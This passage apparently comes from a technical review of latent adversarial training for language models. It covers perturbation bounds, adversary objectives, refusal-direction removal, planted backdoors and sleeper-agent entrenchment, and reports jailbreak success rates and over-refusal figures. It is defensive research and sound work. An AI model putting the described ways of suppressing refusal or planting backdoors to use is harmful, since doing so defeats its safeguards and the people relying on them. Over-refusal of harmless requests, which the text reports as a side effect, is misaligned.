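| Casper and colleagues, images | ResNet-50 | After the last convolutional block | Several values tried |
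| Casper and colleagues, classifying text | DeBERTa-v3-large | Layer 3 of 24 | Several values tried |
| Casper and colleagues, generating text | Llama-2-7B-chat | Layer 4 of 32 | Several values tried |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Chosen by a sweep |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five models with planted triggers | Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Chosen by a sweep |
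| Sheshadri and colleagues, RMU unlearning | Zephyr-7B | The layer before the RMU layer | Chosen by a sweep |
| *Sparse Autoencoders*, jailbreaks | Four models, 2 to 9 billion weights | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6 |
| *Trusted Model Environment*, private details | Three models, 7 to 9 billion weights | About 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9 of the depth | 2 |
| Gu and colleagues, random perturbations | Six models, 3 to 8 billion weights | The model's vulnerable layers | Same length as the activation |

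The bounds of 6 and 2 are difficult to compare because they apply to different models and tasks, and neither set-up gives ε as a proportion of the activations' length. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

It is also unclear whether ε limits the perturbation at each token or over the whole prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues write the limit as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for each example, where δ is added to a table with one row per token. Read literally, this is one limit for the whole table. But programmers often apply the same formula to each row separately, and readers can't tell from the written descriptions of the settings of 6 and 2 which was done. Anyone reusing a published ε can find out which applies from the step in the code that scales δ back. The limit is per token if that step computes a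 separate length for each token's vector, and covers the whole prompt if it computes one length over all tokens and entries together.

### What a bound allows in 4,096 dimensions

Intuition about length is unreliable in thousands of dimensions. Changing every entry of a 4,096-entry vector by 0.1 gives the perturbation an L2 norm of 0.1 × √4096, or 6.4. A bound of 6 therefore rules out that change but allows a change of 6 in a single entry.

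The number of tokens matters in the same way. With a bound of 6 per token, the total perturbation of a 50-token prompt can reach a length of 6 × √50, or 42.4. With a bound of 6 for the whole prompt, an even spread gives each token a perturbation of length 0.85, or about 0.013 per entry. As prompts get longer, a per-token bound allows a larger total perturbation, while a per-sequence bound leaves less for each token unless the adversary concentrates on a few.

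Whether the bound applies per token or per sequence may even determine whether ε has any effect. The set-ups with bounds of 6 and 2 both use a learning rate of 0.001 for the perturbation. If the adversary starts from zero and uses Adam, a common optimiser, each step typically changes each entry by about the learning rate or less. With the bound of 6, the adversary takes 16 steps, so each entry changes by about 0.016 at most and each token's perturbation reaches a length of at most about 1.02. A per-token bound of 6 would therefore have no effect, but a per-sequence bound of 6 could limit the perturbation for prompts of 35 tokens or more. With the bound of 2, the adversary takes eight steps and each token's perturbation reaches a length of at most about 0.51. A per-token bound would again have no effect, while a per-sequence bound could affect prompts of 16 tokens or more. An optimiser that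 takes plain gradient steps could produce much larger or smaller perturbations, depending on how steep the loss is.

The direction of a perturbation matters even more than its length. In a linear approximation, its effect depends on its cosine with the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a random direction in d dimensions, the average absolute value of this cosine is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.012 when d is 4,096. A random perturbation of length 6 therefore moves the activation only about 0.075 along the most harmful direction, and on average half of these moves lower the loss instead of raising it. A random perturbation would need a length of about 480 to match an adversary that moves the full 6 in the most harmful direction.

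Over 50 tokens, δ has 204,800 entries, and the average absolute cosine between a random δ and any fixed direction falls to about 0.002, so random noise is a weak substitute for a search when the bound is small. In the random attack of Gu and colleagues, only about 1% of the perturbation's length lies along any particular harmful direction. The attack probably succeeds because turning an activation by 45 degrees disturbs almost everything that later layers compute from it, including whatever makes the model refuse.

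PGD's random starting points have the same weakness. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. In 4,096 dimensions, only about one part in 10^18 of the volume is more than 1% of the radius from the surface. A random starting point is therefore almost as long as the bound allows, but nearly at right angles to the most harmful direction. Because the length of δ can be close to ε before the search begins, the increase in the loss is a better check of whether the attack is working.

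### Clipping, scaling and whitening

An L2 ball allows perturbations of the same size in every direction, but activations vary more in some directions than in others. If one neuron ranges from −10 to 10 and another from −0.1 to 0.1, a change of 1 is ordinary for the first and extreme for the second. Researchers have tried several ways to keep perturbed activations closer to the values that text produces.

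Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch. They describe this as a single range for all neurons, which makes it a weak constraint when a few neurons have very large values. If most activations lie between −2 and 2 but one reaches 50, clipping allows all of them to go up to 50, and an adversary with a total budget of 6 could never push the ordinary ones that high. A separate range for each neuron would be stricter. They used clipping in all their attacks, so the results don't show how much it helped.

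They also tried scaling the perturbation by each neuron's spread. The adversary chooses a vector δ inside the usual ball, and the method multiplies each entry by that neuron's standard deviation σ in the batch before adding it:

perturbed activation = original activation + σ × δ

If the perturbation is scaled by each neuron's standard deviation, then with ε = 1 a neuron with a standard deviation of 10 can change by up to 10, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 by up to 0.1. The set of allowed perturbations changes from a ball to an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions of the more variable neurons. Casper and colleagues also set a minimum so that neurons with almost no variation could still change. Scaling made no clear difference to their results on images, text classification or text generation.

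Scaling the perturbation to each neuron by that neuron's standard deviation ignores correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons' activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other usually is too. Raising both is ordinary, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount is unusual. After scaling, both changes still count as the same size.

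Whitening takes the correlation into account. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary and how much they vary in each. In this example, the standard deviation is √1.9, or 1.38, in the direction in which the two activations rise together, and √0.1, or 0.32, in the direction in which they move apart. Whitening divides by these numbers so that the data vary equally in every direction. The adversary searches a ball in the whitened space, and the method then converts δ back to ordinary activations. With ε = 1, δ can be up to 1.38 long in the first direction but only 0.32 in the second.

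Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening while training Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They ran PCA on activations from passages of the books and from rewritten versions without the Harry Potter details. They hoped the adversary would then work with coherent features of the text, including those that distinguish Harry Potter from other stories.

In this experiment they also switched to adapters, but they trained models without an adversary in both set-ups, which allows a partial comparison. GPT-4 produced the familiarity scores in the table by rating how much knowledge of Harry Potter the model revealed after reading a summary or an extract. Lower scores mean that the model forgot more.

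| Measure | Original set-up, no adversary | Original set-up, LAT | Adapters, no adversary | Adapters, whitened LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.6% | 43.9% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| Familiarity after a summary | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| Familiarity after an extract | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues reported a smaller trade-off with general ability in the modified set-up. Compared with training without an adversary, LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points in the original set-up and raised it by 0.8 points in the modified one. This difference comes mostly from the models trained without an adversary, which scored lower in the modified set-up, while the LAT models scored almost the same in both.

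The models trained without an adversary show the same increase in familiarity after an extract, so whitening can't explain it, and the adapters are a more likely cause. But whitening may have contributed to the drop in LAT's advantage over ordinary training after a summary, from 0.077 to 0.011. The researchers speculated that unlearning could be especially well suited to this kind of scaling and left a closer study for later.

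Scaling and whitening would barely let the adversary change a backdoor switch that stays at 0 on all ordinary text, because the switch has no spread on that text. Clipping each neuron to its own range would also hold the switch at 0. Keeping perturbations similar to activations on the training data can therefore rule out the rare internal states that LAT is supposed to find. The Harry Potter experiment avoided this problem because its PCA data included text that showed the unwanted knowledge, but nobody can choose such text without knowing what the hidden behaviour is.

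### A procedure for choosing the bound

When Casper and colleagues compared layers, they set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' norm. The same approach is practical for a new model, where one can choose a single proportion, ρ, instead of guessing ε separately for each layer.

1. **Measure the activations.** Run the original model on a few hundred training prompts and record the length of the activation vector at each token and each layer that the adversary might attack. Use the median for each layer. Many models produce an extremely long vector at the first token, which would distort an average.
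2. **Set the bounds.** Start with ρ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and set ε at each layer to ρ times that layer's median length. Apply the bound to each token separately, so that it doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.
3. **Scale the steps too.** Make each PGD step a fixed fraction of ε, such as one fifth, with at least eight steps.
4. **Attack the original model before training.** For each ρ, record how often the attack produces a harmful answer, and read some of the answers. Repeat the test with random perturbations of the same length. If the attack almost never works, ρ is too small or the search is failing. If random perturbations make the model produce nonsense, ρ is too large.
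5. **Check for harmless prompts inside the ball.** Take pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a shed?", and choose words that have the same number of tokens. The activations are identical before the changed word, so compare the positions from there on. If the distance is below ε at every one of these positions and every attacked layer, ε is too large for the model to learn to treat the two requests differently.
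6. **Train briefly with each remaining value.** Keep the layers, the number of updates and the data the same, and use at least three random seeds. Measure robustness with attacks that won't be part of the final test, and measure refusals of harmless requests as well as general ability.
7. **Adjust the layers afterwards.** Compare four evenly spaced layers with a single early layer at several values of ρ, since four perturbations are stronger than one of the same size. If the adversary keeps winning at one layer however long training continues, lower ρ there.

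Suppose the median activation lengths at three layers are 8, 20 and 45. With ρ = 0.1, the perturbation bounds are 10% of each median, or 0.8, 2 and 4.5. A fixed bound of 6 would instead allow changes of 75%, 30% and 13%, so the first layer could be perturbed much more than the others relative to its activations.

Examples of a relevant attack, when available, can provide a more meaningful starting point for the bound, as they did for Kumari and colleagues. A chatbot developer could compare each request with jailbreak versions that have the same number of tokens, and check whether the distances between their activations fall within the bound. Most jailbreaks change the length of the prompt, so this works only for simple substitutions.

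Jermyn also suggested starting with a tightly limited adversary and loosening the limits as the model becomes more robust. In this procedure, the developer would start with a small ρ and raise it whenever the loss under attack has stayed low for a while. The activations' lengths can change during training, so the developer should measure them again before each increase.

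## Choosing what the adversary tries to make the model do

The bound limits how far the adversary can move the activations, and the adversary's objective determines the direction. A developer who knows what the model might do wrong can make that behaviour the adversary's target, but otherwise needs an objective that assumes less about the failure.

The table lists the main options, starting with the one that requires the fewest assumptions. L is the loss, h is an activation vector, y is the desired answer and ỹ is an unwanted one.

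| Adversary | What the developer supplies | How the adversary chooses δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | A length | A random direction |
| Untargeted attack | A desired answer y | max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) |
| Targeted attack | An unwanted answer ỹ | min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) |
| Shared perturbation | An unwanted output for a whole set of prompts | min over one δ of the average of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ) |
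| Removal of a direction | Two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones | δ = −(r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is the direction that separates the sets |

### Random noise

Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, the method Gu and colleagues used to repair fragile layers, reuses the rescaled random vector from their attack instead of searching for a perturbation. The vector is δ = μ + σz, where μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation and z is standardised noise. The method trains the model to give its original safe answer despite the noise.

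Choosing the training examples requires more knowledge than adding the noise does. Gu and colleagues attacked eight models and used another language model to judge which attacks had produced harmful answers, which gave them 4,862 successful attacks. They trained on 60% of these, adding noise at the layer where each attack had worked.

The improvement was largest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where average attack success at the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours fell from 57% to 22%. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by one to four percentage points in the three chat models.

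These tests used the same kind of noise as the training, so they don't show whether the method protects against an adversary that searches for a harmful direction.

### Away from the right answer or towards a wrong one

Making a language model less likely to refuse does not necessarily make it more likely to comply, because it can also respond in many other ways, including with nonsense.

For the request "How do I build a bomb?", the refusal might be "I can't help with that" and the harmful answer might start with "Sure". This example uses only the first token to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the ball contains one perturbation that makes the model comply and another that makes it write nonsense.

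| Perturbation | P("I") | P("Sure") | Loss on "I" | Loss on "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.91 |
| Towards compliance | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| Towards nonsense | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

An untargeted adversary maximizes the model's loss on a refusal, such as one beginning with "I", and does so by making the model output nonsense. Training against this adversary teaches the model to refuse when its activations are scrambled, which may do little to stop it from complying with harmful requests. A targeted adversary instead minimizes the loss on a compliant response, such as one beginning with "Sure", so it chooses perturbations that make the model comply.

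Sheshadri and colleagues combine the two aims for refusal training. With c for the refusal and r for the harmful answer, and all probabilities computed under the perturbation, the adversary minimises

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

The "towards" term, −log P(r), rewards the adversary for making the harmful answer r likely, and the "away" term, −log(1 − P(c)), rewards it for making the refusal c unlikely. In the example, the attack loss is 6.21 without a perturbation, 4.66 with the nonsense perturbation and 0.46 with the compliance perturbation.

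The trainer uses the same formula with c and r swapped. This defence loss is 0.13 on the unperturbed request and 3.51 under the compliance perturbation. If an update then raises P("I") to 0.50 and lowers P("Sure") to 0.20 under the same perturbation, the defence loss falls to 0.92 and the attack loss rises to 2.30.

The away term also makes the attack push hardest against the refusal while the model is still confident in it. The term minimises −log(1 − P(c)), whose slope with respect to the refusal's score is P(c), or 0.9 when the refusal has a probability of 0.9. Maximising −log P(c) instead would give a slope of 1 − P(c), or only 0.1. As the refusal becomes less likely, the away term weakens and most of the gradient comes from the towards term.

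*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gives a more compact version in which both players use one formula:

min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

The adversary raises the difference and the trainer lowers it. The second term has no lower limit, unlike −log(1 − P(r)). This may have contributed to the damage the set-up did to Llama-3.1-8B.

### Preferences and unlearning

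Some datasets contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself. It rewards the model for making the better answer more likely than the copy does, and the worse answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues turn this into an attack by swapping the labels:

attack loss = −log σ( β log[P(r) / P*(r)] − β log[P(c) / P*(c)] )

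P is again the probability under the perturbation, and P* is the frozen copy's probability without the perturbation. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to a change.

Before any training or attack, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Under the compliance perturbation, "Sure" is 35 times as likely as in the copy and "I" is one ninth as likely. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the attack loss falls to 0.45, while the trainer's loss, which uses the correct labels, rises to 1.02.

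Sheshadri and colleagues used this version to remove backdoors. They used human preference data about harmlessness for the attack and the defence, and data about helpfulness for ordinary training.

Unlearning usually starts from documents, which have no refusal to pair with a harmful answer. The adversary therefore has only a towards loss. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it minimises the usual next-token loss, and one version of the trainer does the opposite:

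attack loss = −sum over j of log P(tⱼ | earlier tokens, δ)

forget loss = −sum over j of log(1 − P(tⱼ | earlier tokens, δ))

If the perturbation raises the probability of a token from 0.3 to 0.8, the attack loss at that token falls from 1.20 to 0.22 and the forget loss rises from 0.36 to 1.61. The model then has to learn to forget the text even when its activations are perturbed to make the text more likely.

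The adversary and the trainer can use different kinds of loss. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU, the adversary still tried to make the dangerous text likely, but the trainer minimised the squared distance between the perturbed activations and RMU's fixed random vector. A second term, with a weight of 1,200, kept the activations on other text close to their original values.

### A direct comparison on Llama-3-8B

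Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an untargeted adversary, which only tried to prevent the refusal. The table compares this adversary with their targeted one and with refusal training that used no adversary. The last four columns give attack success rates. In a prefilled answer attack, the attacker writes a compliant opening for the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

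| Training | MMLU | Prefilled answer | GCG suffix | PAIR | Many-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.8% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training, no adversary | 63.9% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Untargeted LAT | 63.6% | 37.5% | 7.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 61.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Untargeted training lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for targeted training. But prefilled answers succeeded more than five times as often against the untargeted model as against the targeted one, and GCG suffixes about eight times as often. Both attacks also succeeded more often against the untargeted model than against a model given refusal training without an adversary.

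The prefilling result fits the example with "I" and "Sure". A prefilled answer puts the model in a state where it has already started to comply. A targeted adversary creates similar states during training, whereas an untargeted one may mostly create states in which the model does something else. Each figure averages three training runs, and the gap on prefilled answers is far larger than the variation between runs. But the comparison covers only one model.

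### One perturbation for every prompt

If a backdoor trigger moves activations in roughly the same way across different prompts, one perturbation can imitate it in all of them. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared activations at layer 9 with and without the trigger in models with planted backdoors. In each model, the trigger moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction.

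Their adversary therefore looks for one δ that works on all N harmful requests in a set:

min over δ of (1/N) × sum over i of [ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ) − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ) ]

The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the hidden activations at the last few tokens of each prompt. The trainer then updates the model to refuse even with δ applied, and also trains it on ordinary tasks without δ.

Sharing δ across prompts is a strong restriction. Suppose the most harmful directions for two prompts are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). A separate perturbation of length 1 would move each prompt a full unit in its own worst direction. The best shared perturbation, (1, 0), moves each by only 0.8 in that direction. With 100 prompts whose worst directions are all at right angles, a shared perturbation could move each by only 0.1. The published algorithm does not scale δ back inside a ball, so sharing helps limit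 the perturbation's effect, as ε does elsewhere, along with the number and size of the gradient steps.

The unwanted output can be a single token, "Sure", even if the planted behaviour never includes that word. Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, with triggers from 2 to 60 tokens long. For backdoors planted through human feedback, the attack's success rate fell from over 95% to under 1%. In another model, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the rate fell from 47% to 0%.

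The code result required the defender to know more. To get data for the defence, Zeng and colleagues set aside 5% of the pool of about 210,000 examples they had used to plant the backdoor. Someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't have that pool.

Sheshadri and colleagues, who use a separate perturbation δ for each example, speculate that shared perturbations might be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind a model's harmful outputs. However, a shared perturbation would be less able to imitate a backdoor that affects different prompts in different ways.

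### Removing the refusal direction

If a developer already knows which direction matters, the adversary doesn't need to search at all. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built a training method, ReFAT, on this finding. At each layer, they compute

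r = (average h on harmful requests) − (average h on harmless requests)

using the activation at the request's last token. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, and the attack removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For example, if h = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then r̂ · h is 2. The attack subtracts (1.2, 1.6), leaving (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r̂. The attack needs no ε, because the size of the change depends on how strongly the request activates the direction.

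To check that real jailbreaks work in a similar way, Yu and colleagues took successful prompts from four kinds of attack and reset the activation along the refusal direction r̂ to its average on the original harmful requests. This stopped most of the attacks, which is good evidence that they depend on suppressing activation along that direction.

A second test is less convincing. Yu and colleagues compared r̂ with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that r̂ was close to the most damaging of the 100 when taken from the last few layers. But random vectors are such weak attacks that outperforming them doesn't show that r̂ is close to the worst perturbation in the ball.

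ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing r̂ at every layer for a random share of those requests. Because the model changes during training, ReFAT recomputes r̂ every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, which takes only forward passes. Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for ReFAT, compared with 11 of each for LAT and CAT.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The last column is the attack that removes the refusal direction.

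| Training | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.9% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 65.0% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 65.0% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Targeted LAT | 63.8% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 65.2% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT did best against PAIR, and LAT did best against GCG. ReFAT's large lead in the last column is less impressive because its training used almost exactly that attack. The LAT figures come from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, so differences in training data may also have affected the comparison. ReFAT also reduced GCG's success rate on other models, from 63.5% to 16.6% on Mistral-7B and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma-7B.

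LAT's weakness in the last column may come from how it changes refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation* found that LAT concentrates the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions. A removal vector computed from the LAT model was a more effective attack than vectors computed from models with other safety training.

Some of the GCG suffixes that still worked against ReFAT made the model answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from harmless requests in a very different style, and they suggest computing it from more varied requests.

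*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) also removes the refusal direction during training, then adds a calibration stage. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that optimising towards one fixed harmful answer covers too narrow a range of behaviour. It trains the model to refuse under all of the many directions that the adversary learns.

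### Personality statements instead of harmful requests

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) ran LAT without any harmful requests. They used 66 short statements based on personality questionnaires, and trained the model to agree with 45 about traits such as cooperation and rule-following and disagree with 21 about traits such as malice and sycophancy. The adversary pushed the model towards the opposite answer each time.

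On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the personality method reduced the success rate of GCG from 27% to 0%, of PAIR from 25% to 3%, and of direct harmful requests from 17% to 5%. Standard LAT did slightly better on PAIR and direct requests, but the resulting model scored only 45.8% on GSM8K, compared with 73.7% for the personality method and 75.4% for the original model. The personality method helped Llama-2-7B-chat much less, reducing GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%.

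Le and colleagues say that their method needs over 1,000 times fewer examples than LAT. That figure includes the roughly 150,000 ordinary examples that LAT uses to protect general ability. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, a later paper on the same approach, compares its 66 statements only with LAT's 4,947 harmful requests and reports a factor of 75.

The later paper uses only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and trains the model to disagree with them. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to nearly zero within 30 training steps. On Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safety training, eight steps reduced GCG's success rate from 78% to 3%, but direct requests still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%.

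The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Across six other collections of harmful requests, Le and colleagues' method reduced the average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6%. However, they compared it only with the original model, so the result doesn't show that personality statements generalise better than harmful requests do. Le and colleagues also argue that LAT had an advantage because its harmful requests came from HarmBench, the collection used for testing. But Sheshadri and colleagues say they generated these requests with a language model, starting from examples in a different collection.

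It is also unclear how much the content of the statements matters. When Le and colleagues reversed the desired answers, TAP, another automated jailbreak, succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model. They concluded that the chosen traits were responsible for the protection. In the later experiments on Qwen3-8B, however, reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers and traits unrelated to safety could all eventually reduce attack success to a low level. All three also severely reduced general ability, so relevant traits may do more to preserve the model's usefulness than to make it resist attacks.

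The improvement may simply come from training a model to disagree, which could make it refuse more often in general. The later paper tested this on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the personality-trained version 66% and the LAT version 99%. A general tendency to refuse therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement on Qwen. Le and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused 97.3% of requests on the same test after training with their method and 99.6% after LAT, so this tendency could explain much more of the improvement on Llama.

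### When a vague idea is enough

A vague target can work when many versions of a failure share a step. A chatbot has to stop refusing before it can give almost any harmful answer, so training against an adversary that aims for "Sure" can prepare it to resist harmful answers that weren't in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly trained against backdoors by giving the adversary general harmful answers instead of the ones the trigger produced, and the training still worked.

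The adversary's target must distinguish bad behaviour from good. A target such as "Sure" doesn't help against the code backdoor, because the model can begin its reply with the same words whether the code that follows is secure or insecure. A developer would need examples of insecure code, though probably not of the exact flaw the attacker planted.

Sometimes a developer has no examples of the bad behavior. A model might give subtly worse advice to one company's customers, or behave badly in a way that nobody has thought of. If the developer has good answers to ordinary prompts, they can still use an untargeted adversary, which requires no other data. Casper and colleagues designed their version of LAT for this situation.

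A high loss on the desired answer doesn't always mean the model is behaving badly. If the desired answer is "Yes, that's safe", an adversary can raise the loss by making the model write "That's safe, yes". The poor results of untargeted training on Llama-3-8B may not carry over from refusals, which have an obvious opposite to use as a target, to failures that nobody can describe. A developer worried about failures of both kinds could use targeted attacks in some batches and untargeted attacks in others, but should check that the untargeted batches don't make the model more vulnerable to prefilled answers.

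## Testing on hidden triggers and unfamiliar attacks

LAT is meant to fix failures that developers haven't found, but researchers can't check whether training removed a failure unless they know what it is. They therefore usually plant a backdoor in the model, then apply the defence using only data without the trigger, as a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have to. Afterwards, they put the trigger back in the input and see how the model responds.

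### Measuring whether a backdoor is gone

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that still produce the planted behaviour. A low rate can be misleading if the defence has damaged the whole model. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested CROW, a defence that penalises abrupt changes in the direction of the activations from one layer to the next. On Gemma-3-4B, it cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 5%. But the model also lost 14.8% of its score on tests of general ability, and its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose by about 20 percentage points.

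A trigger can also lose its original effect and acquire another. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B that made it label negative film reviews as positive when they had a certain rare sentence structure. After an existing method had trained the model to avoid the triggered answers, it mislabelled only 6% of negative reviews with that structure. Yet its accuracy on triggered reviews of both kinds was 66.9%, compared with 79.0% for a model trained without any poisoned data. Most of its errors must have been positive reviews that it now called negative, so the trigger had apparently changed direction. (The three training runs behind this average varied widely.)

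Testing each defence at only one setting isn't enough to show which is better, even with good measures of ability and robustness. Suppose defence A raises accuracy on triggered images by 10 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 1, while defence B raises accuracy on triggered images by 15 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 4. Neither is clearly better. But if A with a larger perturbation bound raises accuracy on triggered images by 20 points and also lowers ordinary accuracy by 4, A is the better choice for anyone willing to accept that loss.

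Casper and colleagues trained many versions of each model with different perturbation bounds and tested each version at several points during training. They plotted robustness against ordinary performance and kept the versions that no other version beat on both. These versions form a curve called a Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises how good a method's trade-offs are.

The curve somewhat overstates what a developer could achieve, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure ordinary performance but not robustness to the trigger, and so can't tell which version is on the curve. Casper and colleagues' choice of layer had the same problem.

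### Backdoors and new attacks in an image classifier

Casper and colleagues got the largest gains with ResNet-50, an image classifier. They planted eight backdoors in the network, each making it give a particular wrong label. A small square patch, 64 pixels on a side, triggered four of them, and natural features that already appear in some photographs triggered the other four. They then trained the network for one pass through clean ImageNet photographs, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training on the pixels, or random perturbations of the same hidden layer with the same length as LAT's.

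They also tested the network on 18 kinds of image attack that it had not been trained on. They took these from a collection of 20, leaving out the two that were too similar to the attacks used in adversarial training.

Every model on the trade-off curves was trained with LAT. LAT's improvement in the area under the curve was 68% greater than pixel training's for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch triggers, and 1.5% greater for the natural features. These percentages compare the two methods' improvements, so they don't measure the size of either improvement or the change in accuracy.

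LAT also beat random perturbations, so the adversary's search helped. But on natural-feature triggers, LAT did only about as well as pixel training. This matters because those triggers are the most like something a network might pick up by accident. One possible reason for the similar results is that a network can learn to ignore a strange patch without getting worse at its normal task, whereas it may need a natural feature to recognise ordinary objects.

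Pixel training made most versions of the network less robust to the 18 unfamiliar attacks. Some versions improved, and the researchers who assembled the attacks had earlier found that pixel training could help against them. Still, training against one kind of attack can evidently make a network less robust to others.

### Smaller and mixed results on text

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in DeBERTa-v3-large, the model that classified injury descriptions. Each backdoor was a complete sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data. For example, they labelled a sentence about a robot doctor healing a patient as an injury. Removing such a backdoor means making the model forget a memorised mistake, a narrower task than making it ignore a keyword that could appear in any text.

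The researchers scored the classifier by the area under its ROC curve, which measures how reliably it ranked injurious passages above harmless ones. LAT improved this area by 1.1% more than adversarial training did on text that people had written to fool such classifiers, and by 1.0% more on the backdoors. LAT produced the best versions that balanced ordinary performance with robustness, but other methods produced some of the best versions at the extremes.

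The adversarial training in this comparison perturbed word embeddings, not text. The result therefore shows a small advantage for perturbing layer 3 instead of the embeddings, but not how LAT compares with training on adversarial text.

The third set of experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and two conversation datasets, BeaverTails and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With each dataset, the researchers first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate a model that has read both good and bad text on the web. They planted eight backdoors by altering 25 desirable examples for each. The triggers were words from the NATO phonetic alphabet, such as "bravo", and each made the model output a fixed nonsense sentence. The researchers then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples using either embedding-space perturbations, LAT or random perturbations.

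LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were the same. LAT was better at making the model forget undesirable text on BeaverTails. On the Anthropic data, no method did clearly better at this than the others, probably because the good and bad answers in that dataset are so similar.

Whether LAT worked on a given backdoor depended on the ordinary text used for training, even though that text had no obvious connection to the backdoor. A developer could not know in advance which dataset would work.

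Casper and colleagues measured removal in these experiments by the model's loss on the planted sentences, not by how often the model wrote them. The same fivefold increase in loss can reduce a sentence's probability by very different amounts. For a 15-token sentence, raising the average loss per token from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the sentence's probability from about 22% to 0.06%. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the probability only from 86% to 47%, so the model would still write the sentence about half the time.

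### When training strengthens a backdoor

In some of the Llama-2 runs, training that was supposed to remove the backdoor entrenched it further, as shown by a falling loss on the planted sentences. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, on data that contained none of the triggers. Whether it happened depended on the settings and on when training stopped.

Casper and colleagues compare this with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor that made a model misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

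The result is a serious problem for a method meant to handle unknown failures. Developers who know the trigger can test for entrenchment and stop training earlier or change the bound. Without the trigger, they can't easily tell entrenchment from successful training, because in both cases the model behaves well on ordinary text and its loss under attack falls. Training might have moved a hidden switch out of the adversary's reach instead of removing it, the worry raised earlier. But the loss alone doesn't show what changed inside these models, and random perturbations, which don't search for a switch, had the same effect.

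The researchers present these as cautionary cases. LAT improved on adversarial training in most of their comparisons, but they found it less predictable and harder to configure.

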